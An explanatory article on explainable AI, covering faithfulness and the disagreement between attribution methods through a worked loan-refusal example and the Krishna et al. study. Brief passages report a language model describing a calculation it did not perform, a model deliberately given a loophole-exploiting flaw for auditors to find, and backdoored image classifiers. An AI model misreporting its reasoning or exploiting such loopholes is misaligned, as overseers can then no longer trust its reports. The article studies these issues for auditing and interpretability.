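# Explainable AI: making complex models understandable when explanations disagree

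## What explainable AI is meant to do, and for whom

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research on how to make the decisions of complex AI models understandable to the people who build, use or check the models, and to those whose loans or diagnoses depend on them. Researchers usually do this by producing explanations, such as a list of the facts about a loan applicant that counted most towards a refusal. They have developed many methods for this, which often give conflicting explanations of the same decision. How much these conflicts matter depends on what the explanations are for.

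### Accurate and incomprehensible

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote, but most modern AI models are built from examples. A developer sets up a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and feeds in the examples. After each mistake, an algorithm changes the weights slightly to bring the next answer closer to the right one. After enough rounds the formula predicts well, although nobody has written a rule for it. The developer can print out every weight, but there may be billions, and a single weight seldom means anything by itself.

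In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that when such a system summarises a financial document, its makers do not know precisely why it chooses certain words over others. He quoted a colleague's remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, also lists poor understanding of models' inner workings among the reasons AI's risks are hard to manage.

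For example, ophthalmologists looking at a photograph of a retina cannot tell whether it is a man's or a woman's any better than chance, according to psychophysical evidence that *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) cites. A neural network shown one photograph of each sex can tell which is which about 97 times in 100. Yet the features behind this ability "remain elusive", according to Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, even after researchers have drawn heat maps of the regions that most influenced the network's output.

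The same team had also built something readable. They took 42 measurements from each photograph, such as the angles of the blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, and fitted a regression, a formula that gives each measurement one weight and adds up the results. It identified sex correctly in 80.4% of people over 40. From its weights the researchers could read off that women tend to have more oval discs, vessels closer to the centre of vision and a greener tint around the disc. (The 97 and the 80.4 measure different things in different populations, so the gap between them is only rough. Yamashita and colleagues do take it as a sign that their 42 measurements miss part of the difference.)

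The regression is an *inherently interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to read directly, like a short rule list or a scorecard. The heat map is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, made a similar distinction and warned that simple models are not always clear. A rule list can be too long to follow, and a weight in a linear model can change sign when the model includes other variables. For example, vaccination may appear to go with more flu or with less, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age and weak immunity.

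Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation covers one decision, such as a bank's refusal of a particular loan, while a *global* one describes the whole model. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggested that scientists and people looking for bias may need global explanations, and that anyone who has to justify a single decision needs a local one.

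### Why accuracy was not enough

People may want a model's reasons even when it is right as often as the retina network. In 2016 Lipton argued that they want interpretability because what training optimises differs from what they care about once the model is in use. An employer, for example, wants a hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and legal, but cannot directly optimise for ethics or legality.

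A year later Doshi-Velez and Kim called this gap "incompleteness" in the statement of the problem and distinguished it from ordinary uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, but nobody can list in advance every way a credit model might discriminate. They saw no need for explanations where nothing important is missing. Machines that sort letters by postal code can do without them, either because errors have minor consequences or because long experience has validated the system.

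DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, formulated a programme on explainable AI in 2015, started it in 2017 and ended it in 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021). In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha described explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. They meant these systems for end users who must act on a machine's advice, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's alerts to pursue. They wanted such users to trust the system "appropriately", which includes doubting it when doubt is warranted.

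### Four audiences

By 2021 DARPA had broadened its view of who explanations are for, and slides by its Matt Turek included developers and regulators alongside end users. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four groups: developers, professionals who decide with a model's help, people subject to the decisions, and auditors. These groups want different things and start with different knowledge. A developer knows the technology but often little about medicine or banking, a doctor knows medicine but often little about the technology, and a patient may know neither. One person can hold several of these roles.

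Developers want to find faults that good test scores don't reveal. Lipton retells a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, in which a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than others. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that had lowered their risk. Finding the problem required looking at how the model used asthma, because more test records of the same kind would have contained the same pattern.

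Explanations are useful to professionals when they help them decide whether to accept a model's suggestion or overrule it. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight professional sleep scorers to mark brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. The scorers worked unaided, with a model that gave only its output, or with a model that also gave explanations. When they used the model to check their finished scoring, the version with explanations improved their median performance at finding individual events by about 30% over the version without them, but it also took more time. The sample was small, and the explanations covered the model's confidence and decision threshold as well as *feature attributions* (numbers that give each input's part in the output), so the improvement cannot be credited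 to the attributions alone.

People affected by a decision ask why it was made and what they could do to change it. Explainable AI has had less success in helping them. The closest example of success in Lipton's paper comes from US credit scoring, where the company FICO trained its models with logistic regression, a readable kind of formula, and named interpretability as a reason. FICO and the credit bureau Experian have both suggested guides to raising one's score, so borrowers can learn which factors count and work on them. Lipton, though, offers this as an example of people gaming a model. Borrowers can raise their scores by getting a higher credit limit and spending no more than before, without becoming any better able to repay. The guides are also global, meaning that they explain how scores work in general but not why a lender refused a particular borrower.

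Auditors check whether a system is fair, safe and lawful, often without having built it. At Anthropic, one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Amodei reports that several teams succeeded and that some of them made productive use of tools for looking inside the model. This doesn't show that the tools made the difference. A result from the DARPA programme comes closer because it includes a comparison. The task was to spot image classifiers that an attacker had altered to fail in response to a hidden trigger. According to Turek, a person with an explanation tool did better than the automated detectors of September 2020 did alone.

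An explanation that serves one of these audiences may be useless to another. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for a common framework for explanation methods, adds that neither a readable model nor a plausible post-hoc explanation automatically meets the needs of the person who receives it, so someone has to test whether it does.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels at which to run such tests.

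- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users on real tasks. Doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanations, and the researcher counts the errors. The sleep study is of this kind. The two authors also wanted a comparison with explanations written by people, to see how much help a good explanation can give.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation puts people, often lay people, on simplified tasks. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change in the input to change the output.
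- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people. The researcher picks a formal measure to stand in for quality, such as how few features an explanation mentions, and computes it.

The third level requires the fewest resources, but its validity depends on the other two. Shortness, for example, is a sign of a good explanation only if somebody has shown that short explanations help. Gunning and Aha similarly wrote that an automatic measure would be convenient, but that the test of an explanation is how it aids its users. The DARPA studies later involved 12,700 participants. But Kraft and colleagues cite surveys in which only about 20% of evaluations of explanations included any user study, and only about 5% tested real users on real tasks.

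Experiments with people also have a limitation, however. A reader's approval cannot establish that an explanation describes the model correctly, because that depends on how the model works.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, give an example of the second without the first. Their system uses language models to turn feature attributions into prose for patients, clinicians or data scientists. For one patient whom a model had rated as likely to have a stroke, a draft listed hypertension among the reasons for the rating. Few readers would have doubted it, since high blood pressure is a familiar risk factor for stroke. But in this patient's attributions, which came from a widely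 used method called SHAP, hypertension had counted *against* the stroke prediction. An automated reviewer caught the reversal and sent the draft back. (Strictly, the draft was unfaithful to the attributions. Whether the attributions were faithful to the model is a further question.)

A language model's explanation of its answer can also differ from how it produced that answer. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's model Claude stated it had run a calculation. Josh Batson, who helped trace the model's internal steps, said the researchers had found "no evidence at all of this having occurred".

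The pneumonia model shows the reverse. "Asthma lowers this patient's risk" is a faithful account of what that model computed, and it was worth knowing because a doctor would find it absurd. People asked to pick the explanation they prefer could easily have rejected it. Lipton warned in 2016 that developers who tune explanations to please their readers may end up, deliberately or not, with ones that are "misleading but plausible".

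### Three sorts of conflict

Suppose that a bank's model turns down a loan application, and that the bank wants to explain why.

When two post-hoc methods are run on the same model and the same credit refusal, one might rank income as the most important factor and the other length of credit history. This is *disagreement between methods*. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, trace it to the lack of an agreed definition of a good explanation. Methods such as LIME, SHAP and those that use gradients rest on different assumptions, so their results can differ even when each is faithful on its own terms. The same method can also give different results under different settings, which the user may not know about.

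The bank might instead run one method twice, with the same settings, and get two different lists. Some methods query the model about randomly generated variants of the applicant, and a second run draws different variants. The explanation then lacks *stability*, the degree to which an explanation stays the same when someone reruns the method or retrains the model. Bove and colleagues also call explanations "unstable" when they differ sharply between two similar applicants. The method isn't necessarily at fault in that case, because faithful explanations must differ if the model itself treats the two applicants very differently.

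Finally, the bank might train a second model that predicts defaults as well as the first. If one model relies on income and the other on credit history, their explanations of the same refusal will conflict, though each may be correct about its own model. This *disagreement between models* arises from the *Rashomon effect*, the existence of many models that predict about equally well but rely on different features. Even a perfect explanation method would not remove this conflict, because the models themselves differ.

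Any of these conflicts threatens the purpose of explaining, because the user is left with two accounts of one decision and no way to choose between them. The applicant does not know whether to seek a higher income or wait for a longer credit history, and an auditor who sees a suspicious feature in only one list cannot tell whether the model has a problem. Checking the accuracy of the prediction does not help, since both accounts explain the same prediction, and the more plausible one may be wrong. Bove and colleagues report that users in this position lose trust and reject the whole system, or choose an explanation on questionable grounds, such as the popularity of the method behind it. They add that a provider with something to hide can exploit the disagreement by showing whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look reasonable.

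## How the main methods explain one refused loan

Explanation methods can conflict even when each is faithful on its own terms. The easiest way to see this is to run the main methods on a scoring formula short enough to check by hand. The formula here adapts an example from *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), which studies the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit.

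Such an *adverse action notice* states the "principal reasons" for the refusal. These must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The rules do not prescribe a single way to select the reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed using Shapley values, one of the methods below, and the bank later filed a patent application for the procedure.

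### A score with one joint effect

Suppose that a bank's model considers four factors: a short credit history (*h*), high utilisation (*u*), which means that the applicant already uses much of the credit available to them, delinquency (*d*), or late payments, and inquiries (*q*), or recent applications for credit elsewhere. Each factor is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. The score measures risk, so higher is worse:

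s = 4hu + 3d + 2.5q

The bank refuses anyone who scores above 6. The applicant has all four factors and scores 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5. The methods compare the applicant with a *reference*, an approved customer who has none of the factors and scores 0.

Delinquency always adds 3 points and inquiries always add 2.5. The term 4hu is an *interaction*, meaning that a short history and high utilisation together add 4 points, but either one alone adds nothing. Methods that give each factor a single number differ in how they assign those 4 points.

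Shanklin and colleagues give the effect sizes and the Shapley result, and they observe that correcting either interacting factor removes all 4 points. The threshold of 6 and the rest of the arithmetic are additions to their example.

### One factor at a time, and the gradient

The simplest method is to set one factor to its reference value, leave the others alone and see how far the score falls:

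effect of factor i = s(applicant) − s(applicant with factor i set to 0)

Removing the short history lowers the score from 9.5 to 5.5, a drop of 4. Removing the high utilisation also lowers it by 4, removing delinquency lowers it by 3, and removing inquiries lowers it by 2.5. In the order *h*, *u*, *d*, *q*, the result is (4, 4, 3, 2.5). Image researchers call this method *occlusion* because they cover one patch of a picture at a time and record the change in the output.

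The four numbers add up to 13.5, although only 9.5 points separate the applicant from the reference. The sum is 4 points too high because it counts the joint effect of history and utilisation twice, once for each factor. Adding the numbers is therefore wrong, but each one is still correct for a single correction, since correcting either history or utilisation would remove all 4 points.

A *gradient*, written ∂s/∂xᵢ for factor i, is the rate at which the score changes when that factor changes by a tiny amount. Calculating it requires letting the factors take values between 0 and 1, as the inputs of a neural network usually can. The gradients here are 4u for history, 4h for utilisation, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. Every factor is 1 for the applicant, so the gradients are (4, 4, 3, 2.5). These match the one-at-a-time results because the score is linear in each factor when the others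 are fixed. The two would differ for a curved score.

Gradients are cheap, since a computer can get them for every input of a network in a single backward pass. But a gradient by itself is a rate and not a contribution. In a linear model, the contribution of a feature is its weight multiplied by its value, so a common variant is *gradient times input*:

attribution of factor i = xᵢ × ∂s/∂xᵢ

All the applicant's inputs are 1, so multiplying by them changes nothing. This depends on how the bank coded its data. If it had recorded each favourable condition as 1 (such as "long history" or "low utilisation"), the model could make exactly the same decisions, but this applicant's inputs would all be 0, and so would all four attributions. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in images. If black is coded as 0, multiplying by the input can never highlight a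 black ball on a white background.

Gradients also fail where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, which would mean that the input had no effect on the result, even though only the input could have raised the output from 0.

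In large image networks there is the further difficulty that gradients can jump about. Smilkov and colleagues moved a picture by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the gradients for one pixel changed substantially along the way, although the network classified every version correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, makes n copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages the gradients:

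SmoothGrad = (1/n) × Σ ∂s/∂x at (x + noise)

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise of 10 to 20% of the input's range generally gave clear maps, and that using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. For the loan, 4 × (1 + noise) averages 4, so SmoothGrad's result approaches (4, 4, 3, 2.5) as the number of copies grows. With 50 copies and 20% noise, the numbers for history and utilisation would each typically be off by about 0.11. One run might therefore rank history slightly above utilisation and the next might reverse them, although the two have identical roles in the formula.

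### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed *Integrated Gradients* to deal with the flat stretches. Instead of taking the gradient only at the applicant, it averages the gradients along the straight line from the reference to the applicant, and multiplies the average by the distance that the factor has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x is the applicant, x′ is the reference, and α is the fraction of the way from the reference to the applicant. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. The input changes by 2, so the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

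All four factors equal α along the path from the approved customer to the refused applicant. The gradient for short history is 4u, which equals 4α on this path, so it rises steadily from 0 to 4 and averages 2. The same calculation gives 2 for utilisation. The gradients for delinquency and inquiries are constant, so their values remain 3 and 2.5. The result is (2, 2, 3, 2.5).

These numbers add up to 9.5, the difference between the two outputs. Integrated Gradients always has this property, called *completeness*, because adding up a function's rates of change along a path gives its total change. (In practice, a program approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at 20 to 300 points.) However, completeness doesn't determine the individual numbers. A path that raised history to 1 before raising utilisation would give all 4 points to utilisation, and the total would still be 9.5.

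Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the model and have the same values, they should receive the same attribution. They argued that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line guarantees this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims. They prove four replacement results, each using a different set of conditions to single out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods.

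When factors are yes-or-no, Integrated Gradients can also produce different main reasons for two models that give every possible applicant the same score, because it relies on scores for inputs no applicant can have, such as being 40% delinquent. For example, replacing 4hu with 4h²u changes no applicant's score, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. But between 0 and 1 the gradients become 8hu for history and 4h² for utilisation, which average 8/3 and 4/3 along the line. Integrated Gradients therefore gives history about 2.67 and utilisation about 1.33, which moves history above inquiries into second place.

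### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

The *Shapley value* avoids those fractional people. It comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among players who may have achieved more together than apart. For the loan, the factors are the players. The calculation starts with the approved customer, switches the factors to the applicant's values one by one, and records how much the score rises at each switch. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results for each factor.

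The four factors can be added in 24 different orders. A short history adds 4 points if high utilisation has already been added, and nothing otherwise. Utilisation comes before history in 12 of the 24 orders, so a short history adds 2 points on average. By symmetry, so does high utilisation. Delinquency always adds 3 points and inquiries always add 2.5, regardless of order. The resulting attributions, (2, 2, 3, 2.5), are the same as those from Integrated Gradients.

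The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same set of factors, S, comes before factor i. With M factors in all, and v(S) for the score when only those in S are switched on, it is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

For short history, only the sets that contain utilisation matter. The sets {u}, {u, d} and {u, q} each have a weight of 2/24, and {u, d, q} has a weight of 6/24. These weights add up to 12/24, or one half, and half of 4 is 2.

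Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP methods on this idea and gave an argument for preferring them. They consider explanations that assign each feature a number and add the numbers up, and they ask for three properties:

- *Local accuracy*: the numbers, with a starting value, add up to the model's output.
- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the case gets 0.
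- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature contributes as much as before or more, whatever the other features are, its number does not go down.

Once it is settled what leaving a feature out means, only the Shapley values have all three. The one-at-a-time numbers fail the first, since 13.5 is not 9.5. (In the loan example, leaving a feature out means giving it the approved customer's value, a variant called Baseline Shapley. Lundberg and Lee themselves average over the values the feature might have had.)

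The drawback is the cost. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every combination of features, which is 16 combinations for the loan but more than a million for 20 features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond that point. KernelSHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, gets round this by turning the problem into a regression. It fits a sum of the form φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M to the model's outputs, where each z is 1 if that feature has the applicant's value and 0 otherwise, and gives each combination the weight

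π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where k is the number of features switched on and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose them. With four factors, a combination with one or three switched on has a weight of ¼ and a combination with two has ⅛. For none or all four, the weight is infinite, which forces the fit to reproduce the reference and the applicant exactly. The best fit is again (2, 2, 3, 2.5). With many features, a program draws a sample of combinations and gets an estimate.

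Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can divide credit differently between the same inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, for a reference of (0, 0) and a case of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between these points, along which the first input is always the smaller, so it gives that input all the credit. Shapley values switch the inputs one at a time and average over both orders. The output rises only at the second switch, so each input gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

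### LIME and the size of the neighbourhood

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The idea is that a complicated model may look simple close to any one case. A program creates variants of the case by removing some of its features, gets the model's output for each, and fits a short linear formula to the results, with more weight on variants that resemble the original. The explanation is the list of weights in that formula. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

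Σ π(z) × (s(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where π(z) is larger for variants closer to the case and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a ban on using more than ten features.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction included words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This useful discovery did not require examining the model's internals.

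In a simplified version for the loan, each variant keeps each of the applicant's four factors with probability p and otherwise sets it to the reference value of 0. The factors vary independently, so the weight for short history in the best linear fit is the average difference between variants with and without a short history. That difference is 4 points when utilisation is high, as it is in a share p of the variants, and zero otherwise. The fitted weights are therefore (4p, 4p, 3, 2.5).

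The number p sets the size of the neighbourhood. When p is close to 1, most variants are nearly identical to the applicant, and the explanation approaches the gradient's (4, 4, 3, 2.5). At p = 0.5, all 16 combinations are equally common, and the explanation equals the Shapley result. As p rises from 0.5, history and utilisation overtake inquiries at p = 0.625 and delinquency at p = 0.75. The main reason given for the refusal therefore changes at p = 0.75, even though the model, applicant and method stay the same.

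Users of LIME set this indirectly. Ribeiro and colleagues use the proximity weight

π(z) = exp(−D² / w²)

where D is the distance between the variant and the case, and w is a width that somebody has to pick. If all combinations are equally common in the sample and D is the ordinary straight-line distance, D² is simply the number of factors that differ from the applicant's. The weighted fit is then identical to the one above with p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/w²)), and p = 0.75 corresponds to a width of about 0.95. A bank that used a width of 1 would report delinquency as the main reason. At 0.9 it would be short history and high utilisation, tied for first place. Nothing about the loan makes one of these widths more correct than the other.

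Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the linear formula fits and showing this to the user, but choosing the width by this measure would always favour the smallest neighbourhood available. The fit improves as the neighbourhood shrinks, because there is less of the interaction for the formula to get wrong. In the example, the formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the score at p = 0.5 and 92% at p = 0.75. Lundberg and Lee object to making such choices by rules of thumb, because LIME then loses local accuracy, consistency or both. Local accuracy fails at p = 0.5, for example, where the fitted formula gives the applicant a score of 8.5 but the true score is 9.5.

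The explanation also varies with the sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting LIME explanations involves uncertainty that users should not overlook, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues describe the method as fairly robust to sampling noise. For this loan, the amount of noise depends on the number of variants. At p = 0.75, the weight for short history would typically be off by about 0.26 with 100 variants, more than enough to reorder the reasons. With the 5,000 variants that Ribeiro and colleagues used in one of their timing tests, it would typically be off by about 0.04.

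### Counterfactual search

A *counterfactual explanation* gives no factor a number. It states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, offer the example of someone who was denied a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. Ideally the change should be as small as possible. For the bank in the example, the search is:

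find the x′ with the smallest distance from x such that s(x′) ≤ 6

With four yes-or-no factors, one can try every combination. If the short history alone were corrected, the score would be 5.5 and the bank would approve the loan. The same goes for utilisation. Correcting only delinquency leaves 6.5 and correcting only inquiries leaves 7, neither of which is low enough, but correcting both lowers the score to 4. Three sets of changes therefore reverse the refusal without including an unnecessary one: *h* alone, *u* alone, or *d* and *q* together.

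All three are true at once, and which is the "smallest" depends on how one measures distance. History and utilisation tie if one counts the number of changes. An applicant might consider the change in utilisation smaller, since paying off a credit card can lower it within months, while a credit history lengthens only with time. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend often giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen for what can actually change, instead of the one closest by some formula.

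Counterfactuals also depend on the bank's threshold, unlike the four-number explanations. If the threshold were lowered from 6 to 5, no single correction would be enough. Correcting any two factors would be enough, except for history and utilisation, which would leave the score at 5.5 because the points removed by the two corrections overlap. These are the two highest-ranked factors in the one-at-a-time and gradient results, so an applicant who took that ranking as advice and corrected the top two would still be refused.

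### A notice with room for two reasons

Suppose the bank's notice lists two principal reasons, which are the top two factors in whichever explanation the bank has calculated.

| Method | h | u | d | q | Reasons in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time, gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad (on average) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | Short history, high utilisation |
| Integrated Gradients, Shapley values, KernelSHAP | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
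| LIME with p = 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| LIME with p = 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, and a tie between history and utilisation |
| LIME with p = 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3 | 2.5 | Short history, high utilisation |
| Counterfactual search | – | – | – | – | History alone, or utilisation alone, or delinquency with inquiries |

The first two notices have no reason in common. The applicant doesn't see the numbers behind them, so replying that those numbers were never meant to be comparable wouldn't help. The data scientists whom Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* mostly accepted that the numbers weren't comparable, and looked at which features came top and in what order.

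Both figures are right. If the applicant corrected the utilisation entry, 4 points would disappear, and 2 points is utilisation's average contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be added. Sarpong and Commey, who work through a similar product of two features, call this "disagreement without error".

A notice that names delinquency and inquiries can still do harm. Suppose the record of high utilisation is a clerical mistake. Fixing it would get the applicant the loan, but as Shanklin and colleagues observe, the notice gives them no reason to check it. If notices exist partly to help people find consequential errors, this counts against choosing the reasons by Shapley value.

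Changing one factor at a time can also mislead, so the bank shouldn't necessarily switch to it. Shanklin and colleagues also consider the reverse case, a penalty that applies if *either* of two factors is present. If 4(h + u − hu) replaces 4hu, a short history or high utilisation is enough to trigger the 4-point penalty, and having both doesn't increase it. For an applicant with both, correcting one leaves the whole penalty in place, so the one-at-a-time effect of each is 0, and so is its gradient. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients still give them 2 each. Using the one-at-a-time method, the bank would tell the applicant that neither factor matters, although together they account for 4 of the 9.5 points.

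## How often explanations disagree, and what practitioners do about it

The loan formula contains an interaction, which is what makes the methods diverge, so it cannot show how often they diverge on real models. Krishna and colleagues made the best-known attempt to find out, published as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2024. They interviewed data scientists, used their answers to define measures of disagreement, applied the measures to real models, and then watched people choose between conflicting explanations.

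### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies in technology and financial services, for half an hour each. All 25 used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often found that the results disagreed. The participants were recruited through their companies' explainable machine learning groups and mailing lists, so they had a special interest in explanations, and the figures may not hold for data scientists in general.

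For 21 of the interviewees, the most critical information in an explanation was which features ranked highest, usually the top five to ten, so they considered two explanations with different top features to disagree. Many also counted it as disagreement if the top features came in a different order (18 people) or had opposite signs (19 people). One interviewee had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against the same denial. Sixteen people looked at the relative order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score.

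### Six measures, worked out for the loan

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the top k features of two explanations, where the user picks k. The other two compare how the explanations order any set of features the user cares about. None of the six uses the sizes of the attributions, which almost all the interviewees declined to compare.

The last column of this table compares the loan's Shapley values, (2, 2, 3, 2.5), with the results of changing one factor at a time, (4, 4, 3, 2.5). Here k = 2 because the notice has room for two reasons.

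| Measure | Definition | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both lists contain | 0 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both lists contain in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both lists contain in the same position with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient for the two rankings, from 1 (same order) to −1 (reversed) | −0.78 |
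| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order | 0.33 |

Feature agreement is 0 because the two notices share no reasons. The next three measures count only features that both lists contain, so they are also 0.

For the rank correlation, tied factors share the average of their positions. In the order *h*, *u*, *d*, *q*, the Shapley ranks are (3.5, 3.5, 1, 2) and the one-at-a-time ranks are (1.5, 1.5, 3, 4). The average rank is 2.5 in both cases. Spearman's coefficient multiplies each factor's two distances from that average, adds up the products, and divides by the spread of the ranks:

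(−1 − 1 − 0.75 − 0.75) / 4.5 = −3.5 / 4.5 ≈ −0.78

The four factors form six pairs for measuring pairwise agreement. Both explanations rank delinquency above inquiries and tie history with utilisation. They order the other four pairs in opposite ways, so they agree on 2 of the 6 pairs.

Krishna and colleagues regard disagreement as non-trivial when a rank correlation is below 0.5 or any of the other measures is below 0.75. The two loan explanations score below these thresholds on all six measures.

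### Six methods on defendants, borrowers, news and pictures

The experiment used LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. It covered six types of model and four datasets:

- COMPAS, with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, whom a commercial tool had rated as low or high risk for reoffending.
- German Credit, with 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants.
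- AG News, a collection of sentences from news articles, which the model sorts by topic. Each word is a feature.
- ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, on which the image network had trained. The explanations were for 1,449 pictures from another collection, PASCAL VOC.

For each of the first two datasets, Krishna and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees. The tree-based models have no gradients, so the researchers could explain them only with LIME and KernelSHAP. For methods that rely on sampling, they either increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized or used far more than earlier work had recommended. Sampling noise should therefore account for little of the disagreement they found.

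With the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 possible pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning the two methods ordered the seven features more nearly in reverse than alike. These were the worst cases, and agreement was typically better. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the gradient and SmoothGrad both disagreed with the other two methods. This is unsurprising given their formulas, because the gradient and SmoothGrad report rates, while the other two report contributions.

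Feature agreement on COMPAS looked better than most of the other measures, partly because Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Any two lists of five must then share at least three features, and two random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71.

Explanations sometimes disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on the dataset with seven, possibly because 20 features can be ordered in many more ways. But when the researchers added datasets with up to 128 features, disagreement did not change drastically overall, although LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest dataset. They also suggest that disagreement may grow with the complexity of the model, because the neural networks produced about as much disagreement as the logistic regressions, or more.

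Explanations disagreed more on the news sentences than on either table of data. For the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Rank agreement is a harsh measure because it counts only words that hold the same position in both lists. The lists A, B, C, D, E and B, C, D, E, A contain the same five words but score 0. Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer version that gives partial credit for close positions and would score these lists at 0.68. On COMPAS, it showed less disagreement. The low scores for news therefore don't rule out some overlap in content, and the gradient and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.27, and KernelSHAP's was only 0.11.

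Agreement was both highest and lowest on images. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues conclude that disagreement may depend heavily on whether the features are regions or pixels, but the comparison can't establish this because the methods also differed. Pixel rankings are also a strict measure of agreement, since two heat maps could highlight the same object and still rank its thousands of pixels differently.

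### The forerunner in language processing

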